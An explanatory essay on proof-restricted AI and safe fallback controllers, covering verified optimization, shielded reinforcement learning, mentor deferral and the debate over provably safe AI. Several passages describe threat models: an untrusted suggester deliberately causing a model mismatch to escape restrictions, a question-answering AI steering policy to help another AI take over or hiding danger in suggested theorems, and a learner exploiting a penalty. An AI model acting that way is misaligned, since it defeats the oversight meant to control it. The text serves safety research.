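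Before the project, the developers had found it increasingly hard to be sure that complex changes, including optimizations, were safe to release. The old process of tests and human review presumably also kept out some good changes. A proof gave the developers a way to accept such changes.

They wrote a simple specification in Dafny and a separate, fast implementation, then proved that the two always give the same answer. For example, the engine has to match text against patterns such as `photo-*.jpg`. The specification does this with a short method whose running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text, while the implementation uses a longer method whose running time grows only with the square of the length.

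The new engine makes decisions about three times as fast as the old one. On four busy services, the average delay fell by 69%, and the delay that only one request in a thousand exceeds fell by 85%. The developers kept optimizing the engine during the trials, for example by not copying data when they could prove that nothing would change it. They never saw an optimization cause a wrong answer.

People wrote these optimizations, so the project tests the proof requirement without a powerful search. The new engine was also a complete rewrite, and an unverified rewrite might have been just as fast. The developers say the proofs made them confident enough to release the new engine.

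The work took four years, and the developers wrote about five lines of specification and proof for every line of the implementation. At one stage, most changes to the code broke at least one proof, even when the proof was unrelated to the change. Repairing these proofs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The developers reduced the problem by leaving less of each proof to the automatic solver, which made the proofs longer but more stable.

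Chakarov and colleagues also ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests. This exposed seven differences, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification, not by the proofs or tools. In one case, they had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the specification simple, but the old engine used them, which occasionally changed a decision. After they fixed all seven, the two engines agreed on $10^{15}$ requests. So even with a working program to copy, they needed a huge amount of testing to establish what counted as the same behaviour.

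### Why program optimization suits the design

In all these cases, the original program or a reference version provides an exact standard of correctness, so nobody has to write down what people value or how the world will respond. Processors can fail, but their instructions have precise definitions, so the proofs don't depend on estimated probabilities.

The speedup also needs no proof, because timing the two programs shows which is faster. The proof only has to show that they give the same results. If the timing is misleading, the user gets a slower program but still the right answers. An agent choosing an action in the physical world usually can't measure the benefit before acting.

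A compiler can also spend hours on a proof, and the faster code can then run billions of times. An agent that faces a new decision every second doesn't have that much time and wouldn't reuse the result as often.

Requiring the same results also prevents the search from proposing a different task or correcting a mistake in the original program, though it can still find a much better way to do the same task. Amazon's developers have a less restrictive rule for new features. They change the specification, prove that the new one is backward compatible with the old, and then prove that the code meets it. But people still decide what the new feature should do. A powerful search component would be most useful if it could make some of those decisions too, and there is no original program to compare them with.

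## Controllers with a safe fallback

A compiler that can't verify a rewrite loses only a possible speedup. A robot, car or aircraft has to do something at every moment, so when a check fails, another controller must act at once. Engineers have built systems with such a fallback since the 1990s, and in some experiments they recorded how often it took over. Most of these systems require a proof only that an action is safe, which is much easier to provide than a proof that it is an improvement.

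### Proving that an action is safe

The Simplex architecture combines two controllers. An advanced one, which may be complex and unverified, normally runs the machine. A simple one with a safety proof takes over when a decision module can't confirm that the machine could still recover after the advanced controller's next action.

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. In one, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, the learner chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In both versions, the shield also works during training, so the learner doesn't have to take unsafe actions in order to learn.

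Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, give a simple example of such a check. A car with adaptive cruise control follows another car and must never hit it. It may speed up towards the leader only if

$$d + vT - \tfrac{1}{2}BT^2 \;\geq\; \frac{(v-BT)^2}{2A}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the cars, $v$ is the rate at which the gap grows (negative if it shrinks), and $T$ is the time until the next decision. $B$ is how hard the car speeds up relative to the leader, and $A$ is how hard it can brake. The left side is the gap at the next decision, and the right side is the distance the car would then need to brake.

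Suppose the gap is shrinking at 2 metres per second, $B$ is 2, $A$ is 4 and $T$ is one second. The car would then need 2 metres to brake. If the gap is 20 metres now, 17 metres will be left, so the car may speed up. If the gap is 4 metres, only 1 metre will be left, so the car has to brake.

Engineers prove once, in advance, that a car obeying this rule never hits the leader. While driving, the car only has to do the arithmetic, so it doesn't search for a proof at each decision. The proof also needs no utility function and no comparison with what the fallback would have achieved, but this means the rule allows poor actions, such as always dropping further back. The suggester-verifier design demands more than safety, so its agent would probably fall back more often than these machines do.

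Sometimes no action is perfectly safe, so the shield has to work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a simulated grid where the agent can slip off a cliff into lava. Before training, the software calculates the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava, and the designers set a threshold for how much risk the shield tolerates. In a second grid, an opponent tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes the opponent plays as well as possible. The paper argues that this lets the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

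Designers can also keep interventions rare by making the checker wait as long as is safe. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts an aircraft's path and takes control only if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It then pulls up and returns control to the pilot. This works because the recovery is short and well understood. A fallback that needs a long time to reach a safe state has to take over much earlier, and so more often.

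### How often a safety layer intervened

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared several safety layers on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and hovering a drone at a fixed point. They trained five learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds.

A set of safe states is first computed for each task. From any state in the set, some action keeps the system in the set under any disturbance within given limits. At each step, the checker computes every state the proposed action could lead to and accepts the action only if all of them are in the set.

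If the checker rejects an action, the safety layer can replace it with a random safe action, an action from a verified failsafe controller, or the closest safe action. Krasowski and colleagues also tested a penalty that reduces the learner's reward during training whenever the layer intervenes. The table shows the drone's average reward after training with four of the algorithms, with the share of steps that the layer changed in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better.

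| Safety layer | PPO, discrete actions | PPO, continuous actions | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −0.11 | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Random safe action | −0.13 (2%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random safe action, with penalty | −0.11 (0%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Failsafe controller | −0.34 (41%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) |
| Failsafe controller, with penalty | −0.19 (1%) | −0.31 (8%) | −0.20 (5%) | −0.17 (4%) |
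| Closest safe action | −0.34 (46%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Every version with a safety layer stayed safe. Without one, the three algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% and earned very poor rewards. The safety layer didn't reduce their rewards, because it prevented failures that would have ruined the task.

Discrete PPO gives a better idea of how much reward the safety layer takes away, because it learned to fly safely without help. With random safe actions and a penalty, it earned the same reward as without a safety layer. With the failsafe controller and no penalty, the layer changed 41% of the agent's actions, and the agent's reward fell from −0.11 to −0.34. The checker was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of fallback and the way the agent was trained. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences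 in the table mean little.

Krasowski and colleagues report that fewer interventions often went with higher rewards, but there are exceptions. For TD3 without a penalty, substituting random safe actions earned a higher reward than switching to the failsafe controller, even though the substitutions occurred in 12% of steps and the switches in only 5%. The reward therefore depends on what the fallback does as well as how often it takes over.

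The penalty encourages the learner to propose actions that will pass. Designers could train a suggester the same way, by penalising it whenever the verifier rejects a proposal. This would lower the fallback rate, but the suggester might achieve that by no longer proposing ambitious ideas. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty could fail altogether if the learner learns to exploit it.

Using the closest safe action led to many interventions, partly because one intervention can cause the next. The closest safe action usually leaves the drone at the edge of the safe region, where fewer actions are safe at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the learner may have almost no safe actions left to choose from.

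The best fallback varies. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study in which a failsafe controller did better than random safe actions, but discrete PPO did better with random ones.

These tasks are also small. The drone's state has only six numbers, and Krasowski and colleagues found that one step of their method required too much computation for much larger systems. Another common way to compute safe sets becomes infeasible when the state has more than four numbers. If engineers have to use a rougher approximation, the checker will reject more safe actions, and the fallback will take over more often than it did here.

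### When the model no longer fits

Safety proofs, like proofs of expected utility, hold only in the model. Fulton and Platzer's controller therefore checks its model as it runs:

1. It compares the last change it observed with the equations in the model.
2. If they agree, it chooses among the actions that the proof covers.
3. If they disagree, it may choose any action.

The third step can be justified because, once the model has failed, its proofs no longer show that the verified actions are safe. An unverified action may then be the only way back to conditions that the model describes.

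Fulton and Platzer tested the controller on adaptive cruise control with a simple learning algorithm. They trained it for 100,000 steps and then ran it from 12,848 starting positions where a crash was avoidable.

| Outcome | Verified actions only | Any action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Falls too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The restricted car never crashed, but it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting positions. It still followed steadily more than six times as often as the unrestricted car, which crashed from most positions. According to the paper's text, the restricted car fell behind less often than the unrestricted one, but these figures contradict that.

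The proof requirement probably wasn't the main reason the restricted car fell behind. The rule lets a car close the gap whenever it has room to brake. The learner was also still improving, and after 1,000 training steps it had followed steadily from only 289 positions. A better learner could have followed much more closely under the same rule. But a count of rejected actions would not show that the car was falling behind, because the rule always allows it to drop back.

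In a second experiment, the simulation randomly shifted the cars' relative position by two units 5% of the time, which the model did not allow for. After the same amount of training, the controller crashed from five starting positions, compared with 10,561 for the unrestricted learner. When Fulton and Platzer raised the rate of these shifts to 50%, the number of crashes rose to 41. Rewarding the controller for returning to conditions that fit the model reduced this to 34.

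This design would be risky with a powerful, untrusted suggester. If a mismatch removes all restrictions, the suggester could cause one on purpose. Designers could have the agent switch to its fallback instead, but the proof that the fallback is safe may depend on the same failed model.

### The freezing robot

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described how caution can stop all useful movement when a robot has to cross a dense crowd. The robot's planner searches for a path that is sure to avoid everyone. Once the crowd is complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman notes that a feasible path typically exists, so the robot is rejecting good actions.

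According to the abstract of the 2010 paper, posted by fish60 (2010) in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010 (fish60)*, this problem has little to do with the predictions of where each person will walk or the uncertainty in those predictions. Even a planner given everyone's exact intended path might find no gap, because people usually get through a crowd by making room for one another.

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to include this cooperation in the robot's predictions. The planner predicts the movements of the robot and the people together, instead of predicting each person's path separately and then looking for a gap. Its predictions can then include some people stepping aside if the robot moves forward.

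The robot was losing good actions because its model was wrong. The new model assumes that people cooperate, but someone looking at a phone may not step aside, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Designers can also relax the safety standard. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often don't count unavoidable collisions caused by others as failures of the robot. Under that standard, a robot may be able to move through a crowd even though it can't prove that nobody will walk into it.

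A frozen robot has a fallback rate of 100%, and waiting longer doesn't help if the crowd stays dense, because the checker will keep rejecting its plans.

### A mentor the agent consults less and less

An agent that learns from its fallback can also come to need it less often. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves this for an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent uses no formal proofs, but the mentor plays the same role as a fallback policy.

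The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It then takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of total probability, $\beta$, for example 95%. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Cohen and Hutter call the agent pessimistic for this reason.

Before each action, it decides whether to defer to the mentor:

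1. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value $X$ that the mentor would achieve in that world.
2. It calculates the value $Y$ of its own best policy in the worst case.
3. It draws a random positive number $Z$, which is sometimes very small.
4. It defers if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$.

The agent tends to defer when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. Each time, it sees what the mentor does and what happens next. Models that predict this badly lose probability, and the remaining ones make increasingly similar predictions. Eventually the agent can do as well as the mentor even in its worst case, so it has little reason to defer.

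Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's chance of deferring to the mentor tends to zero and the value of its own policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's true policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the rewards it receives always stay above some positive minimum. If the true world is not among its models, the theorem doesn't apply, however much the agent observes.

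The theorem also doesn't show how long this takes. If the chance of deferring at step $t$ were $1/t$, the agent would defer only about 14 times in a million steps. If it were $1/\log t$ (with natural logarithms), the agent would still defer at about one step in 14 after a million steps. The theorem is consistent with both. Cohen and Hutter explain that a general limit on the total loss is impossible because some worlds contain traps, mistakes from which no agent can recover. They also have no practical algorithm for an agent with a rich set of models.

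A low fallback rate here doesn't mean that the agent can use every good action. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it. For an event $E$, the probability that the agent respects this precedent for its whole life is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world. The number $c_E$ compares this with the initial probability of a world that is identical except that all rewards stop forever once $E$ happens. If both numbers are one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help by raising the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

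As $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided its models are rich enough to recognise such actions. This protects people from disasters that nobody thought to specify, but it equally prevents unprecedented successes.

The agent can still beat the mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to outperform humans modestly on most tasks. Their argument, which is only informal, is that people often miss patterns that their own observations strongly support.

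A proof-restricted agent doesn't automatically improve in this way. If its axioms stay the same, its set of provable actions does too, no matter how often it uses the fallback.

### Fifty steps in a row

A fallback that rarely takes over at any single step can still be likely to interrupt a long plan. If it takes over at 5% of steps, independently each time, a 50-step plan runs without interruption with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The table gives this probability for other rates and lengths.

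| Fallback rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

For a 90% chance of completing 50 steps without interruption, the rate has to be about 0.2% per step.

How much this matters depends on what an interruption does to the plan. If the fallback only pauses the machine, and the agent can retry the step with a fresh 5% chance of failure, the 50 steps take about 53 attempts on average. If every interruption sends the agent back to the beginning, they take about 240 attempts. If an interruption ends the plan for good, the agent fails 92% of the time.

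Interrupting a hovering drone does little harm because the drone can correct its position at the next step. With SAC and random safe actions, the safety layer changed 5% of the drone's actions, yet this was one of the better results. An interruption does more damage when a half-finished plan is worse than none, as when a car starts to overtake a lorry and then slows down beside it. Some plans also have a deadline, and even a pause can make them fail.

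Suppose a plan of 50 steps is worth 1.00 if it runs without interruption and 0.30 if it doesn't, while using the fallback from the start is worth 0.50. If each step has a 5% chance of triggering the fallback, starting the plan has an expected value of about 0.35, so an agent with an accurate model of its own verifier would not start. The plan becomes worthwhile only if the rate is below about 2.5% per step. At higher rates, the agent forgoes the plan before the verifier has rejected any step, because the risk of a later rejection is too high.

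The calculation is valid only if interruptions are independent, and they often aren't. If one plan in twenty falls back at every step and the others never do, the average rate is still 5%, but 95% of plans run without interruption. This clustering helps most plans but makes waiting useless for the ones that fail. The frozen robot can't count on having only a 5% chance of failure when it tries again, because the cause of the rejection is still there.

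The agent can avoid interruptions by proving something about the whole plan before it starts. High-confidence policy improvement also judges a complete policy in advance, but it uses statistics. In the suggester-verifier design, an action can include the agent's future program, so a single proof could cover all 50 steps and what to do if something goes wrong. The agent would risk rejection only once. But the proof would have to cover everything that might happen during the plan, so it would be longer and harder to find than a proof about one step.

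## The dispute over what proof-restricted systems could do

Program optimizers and cruise controllers can work under a proof requirement because engineers know exactly what they need to prove. Supporters of provably safe AI think people could specify this for drones, laboratories and power grids too. Critics think a proof requirement would rule out most of the tasks that matter. If the critics are right, much of a powerful suggester's ability would go unused, because nobody could state the theorem it should prove for those tasks.

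### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool people have for controlling an AI much more intelligent than they are. However clever the AI is, it can't prove a false theorem, and checking its proofs takes little effort. They cite a Metamath proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore take recommendations from an AI they don't trust, if each one came with a proof of safety.

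In their plan, people write the specifications with help from AI, and AI writes the programs and the proofs. DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips that run AI would not operate without a valid proof. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Each step relies on hardware that requires a proof, so the attack could fail at any of them.

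Tegmark and Omohundro are also optimistic about proof search. If a 100-bit proof splits into two separate halves, the search has to go through about $2^{50}+2^{50}$ candidates (roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$) instead of $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$). Someone still has to find the right place to split it, but programmers do something similar when they divide a large program into small functions. Recent gains in automated proof support this optimism, at least for small programs.

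Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance. They think neural networks are valuable because they are good at learning, and that ordinary code could run what the networks have learned just as efficiently. An AI would extract the algorithm from the network, rewrite it as code and prove that the code meets its specification. Tegmark (2025) conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. If so, the proof requirement would waste less of a stronger suggester's ability. But Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

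Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claim is that this is the only guaranteed way to control such an AI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. Because computers have finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated. Like Hibbard's argument about finite models, this is correct in principle if the machine's rules are known exactly, though the proof could be too long to find. If the rules are only partly known, there may be no proof simply because the axioms are too vague, and the real machine may still be safe.

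*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more flexible proposal. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The strongest guarantee would be a proof that the AI never violates the specification. A weaker one would be a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest would be an estimate of that limit that becomes correct with more computing time, though nobody could be sure how accurate it was at any given moment.

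Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proof-restricted systems could stay competitive with AI without guarantees. Like the shields and safety layers on robots, their verifier requires a proof of safety, rather than a proof that an action is better than the fallback.

### Which goals can be theorems

Some valuable goals are easy to state formally, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Stating other goals formally requires a model of biology, or a definition that nobody has.

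| Goal | What the theorem needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A faster program with the same output | The original program | Proof search |
| A computer that nobody can access without credentials | A model of its software and hardware | Modelling and proof search |
| A DNA synthesiser that can't make any virus on a list | The list and a model of the machine | Modelling |
| A DNA synthesiser that can't make anything harmful | A definition of harm and a model of human biology | Specification and modelling |
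| A good translation of a novel | A definition of a good translation | Specification |

In the translation example, an AI company could prove that its program never sends the text to anyone else, without having to define a good translation. The program could then be as good as the suggester can make it. The basic suggester-verifier design would need that definition, because it requires a proof that the new translation is at least as good as the fallback's. Requiring only safety therefore preserves much more of the suggester's strength, but it also allows bad translations.

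Safety can be hard to specify as well. A program may come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the proof would need a model of that database, including the bug. Cutting the program off from the internet would avoid the problem, but then it couldn't do any task that depends on other computers.

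### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the modelling is hopeless for the most serious threats, at least in the near term. His example is a machine that comes with a proof that it can't make harmful DNA. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

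The simulation would also need data about its starting point. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. The researchers still had to correct errors in the map by hand.

Dickson doesn't deny that proofs are useful for software. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool checked only for errors in the code. He cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

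We also need to know that a proof describes the actual machine. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so Dickson expects any guarantee to require continual physical inspections. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a real example of a mismatch. A circuit diagram may imply that a program can't change a certain memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes the protected cell too.

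Dickson accepts that AI will probably get better at finding proofs, but he doubts it will soon solve the modelling problems, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours. His objections are mostly about modelling, with some about specification, so recent progress in proof search does little to address them.

### The replies

One commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had replaced a narrow proposal with an impossible one. Supporters had suggested machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a human body. The objection seems right, but the narrower theorem provides less protection, because a machine that rejects every virus on a list could still make a new one.

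We can also prove things about a physical system without simulating it. An ideal weight on a spring never gains energy, and stretching the spring by a distance $x$ takes energy $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, where $k$ is its stiffness. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the total energy is 1 joule, the weight can never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting position, and we don't need to know where it started to prove this. Engineers can choose designs with simple limits of this kind, but there may be no such shortcut for a human body or a large neural network.

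Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, makes a more general version of this argument in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model doesn't have to be precise, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, a model might imply only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If a machine is safe at every temperature below 50, its designers don't need the exact temperature or complete data about the starting conditions.

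This answers Dickson's demand for complete data, but as with Steinhardt's simplified model, the extra caution can rule out good actions. Suppose a delivery drone may fly only with a proof that the risk of injuring someone is at most one in a million. If the true risk on a route is one in ten million, but the model only supports a proof that it is at most one in 100,000, the drone has to stay on the ground.

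The disagreement is about whether sound models can be tight enough to be useful. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that they can "risible". Another asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, and what fraction of economically valuable work an AI could do if it were limited to tasks with formal proofs. Knowing that fraction would do a lot to settle how much power the proof requirement wastes.

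Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but adding three virtual springs made the simulation accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This is good evidence that a simple model can support skilled behaviour, but weaker evidence that a proof-restricted system could do the same, because, as she points out, nobody had certified how far the simplified model could be from reality.

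To handle the remaining errors, Ammann proposes checking the model against data while the system runs, as Fulton and Platzer's controller does, and switching to a backup controller if the two stop matching. The guarantee holds only within the model, which answers a commenter's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. She also suggests certifying an AI for short periods, which makes the proofs easier. The AI would then need a new proof for each period, and every renewal would be another chance to end up with the fallback.

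Part of the dispute comes from different ideas about what a guarantee is. Dickson describes supporters as promising a failure rate of zero, a description that fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than it fits Dalrymple and colleagues. Martinez Suñé replied that the specification can include probabilities, so a system might instead come with a proven limit on its failure rate. That limit would still depend on the model of the world.

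Both sides use bridges as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dickson replies that engineers' models produce estimates, not guarantees. The history supports investing in better models, but it also suggests that people can make bridges very safe without a formal proof.

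In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that this could replace generally capable AI, because it wouldn't be competitive. Even if every proof about software became easy to find, customers might still prefer an unrestricted AI that could also do everything else. Better theorem provers wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about the value of the tasks that a proof-restricted system could do.

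### An oracle that may be too safe to be useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an AI restricted to proofs could be safe and still fail to solve the most important problem. He presents the argument in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* as a conversation between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who looks for flaws in her plan.

Alice keeps adding restrictions. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, hides all information about humans from it and limits its answers to a few bits. She then suggests asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob objects that they couldn't trust the answer, since a hostile AI could choose whichever policy helped another hostile AI take over.

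Finally, Alice proposes an AI that only searches for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, stated in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZFC without the axiom of choice). A verifier checks the proof, outputs 1 or 0, and is then destroyed along with the proof. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. People could use it to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, is provable, but he can't see how that would save the world.

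Alice replies that the oracle could advance mathematics further than people could in 200 years. Bob answers that if MIRI had always had such an oracle, its field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of its work is thinking of the right theorems rather than proving them. If the AI were also allowed to suggest theorems, it could influence the design of future AI and might hide something dangerous in its suggestions.

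The restrictions do limit the AI's influence very effectively, because its only choice is whether to reveal a proof it has found. A result of 0 therefore doesn't show that no proof exists. An AI that could choose among a million provable designs would have about 20 bits of influence with each choice. The suggester-verifier design gives the suggester that freedom, which makes it more useful and more dangerous than the oracle.

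Bob's argument is weaker for fields where people already know what they want to prove, as the developers of Amazon's authorization engine did. So a lack of good theorems seriously limits research into new kinds of AI, but it limits engineering with a settled specification much less.

Yudkowsky argued more broadly in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no output of an advanced AI is both something humans can check and enough to protect the world from other dangerous AIs. One objection is that people don't have to check the whole output themselves, because a small program can check a proof about a design that nobody fully understands. But people would still have to understand the theorem and judge whether its model of the world was good enough, so the hardest part of the checking would remain.

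Another objection is that a single output doesn't have to remove all the danger, because verified software, better control of DNA synthesis and similar improvements could each reduce some of it. Bob dismisses these because they don't stop someone else from building a hostile superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to prevent that with worldwide standards for the hardware that runs AI, which would need political agreement as well as proofs. The two sides disagree about whether the provable tasks are valuable enough, not about whether an AI could find the proofs. How valuable the tasks seem depends on whether we compare them with saving the world or with the useful work engineers do now.

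### Doing without a proof for every decision

Fallenstein and Soares, who worked on proof-based agents, wrote in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that realistic agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs. They used formal logic as a simplified model of very reliable reasoning. On this view, if a fully proof-restricted agent wasted a lot of strength, that would be a reason to combine proofs with other kinds of evidence, and their theoretical work could still be useful.

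Yudkowsky and Soares now say they aren't asking people to wait for a proof that a superintelligent AI will be good. They argue in their supplement that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and wouldn't be worth pursuing if it were possible. They oppose building superintelligence because they think it would almost certainly go wrong with current knowledge, not because they want to remove every small risk.

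Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, has also worked on a design without proofs. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber complain that researchers studying self-improvement usually start with an agent and a possible change, and ask whether the agent can prove the change is safe and beneficial. They think it is much more important to ask how the agent would come up with the change and how anyone could build an agent able to evaluate it.

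Their alternative, which they call experience-based AI, emphasizes educating the system. The designers guide its growth through what it experiences and test how well it understands what it has learned. As with the statistical gates, such a system could keep unproven improvements but would lose the guaranteed minimum that a valid proof provides.

The dispute is partly about which problems are harder. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at generating both ideas and proofs, so they concentrate on checking. Steunebrink and his co-authors think it is harder to produce good ideas and to build an agent that can judge them.

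### Research programmes in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes a £59 million plan to build AI agents and decision tools for particular fields, including some that control physical systems. These tools would come with quantitative guarantees and outperform existing methods. ARIA planned to give a single grant of £18 million to start the machine-learning part of the work, Technical Area 2.

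ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that in late 2025 the agency moved away from its original plan for Technical Area 2 and expanded Technical Area 1, which develops the tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple as programme director. The programme is now moving towards practical applications, and ARIA expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

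ARIA (2025) said that it wanted to have an effect sooner, because AI might change society faster than it had expected, and that researchers get results much more quickly in information technology. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on the internet, so more secure software would also protect physical infrastructure. An earlier American programme, led by ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had shown that formal verification can make software much more secure. ARIA hopes AI will make verification faster and cheaper.

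The new focus fits the critics' view that proofs work best for software, where the models are more exact. But ARIA gave speed as a reason for the change, so the change isn't evidence that the original plan was impossible. The programme also can't show yet how much a guarantee would reduce performance in a factory or a power grid, because it has turned to other applications first.

Tegmark is moving in a similar direction. In November 2025, he said that his team was applying its methods to Signal, hoping to produce the first formally verified messaging app. This would be a much larger task than verifying the short programs used in most tests of automated proof. It would still avoid the hardest modelling problems, because the app's designers can specify who should be able to read a message without predicting how people will act on it.

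ARIA's current call for proposals opened on 4 September 2026 and closes on 31 October, with decisions due by 30 November. The agency expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in a given round.
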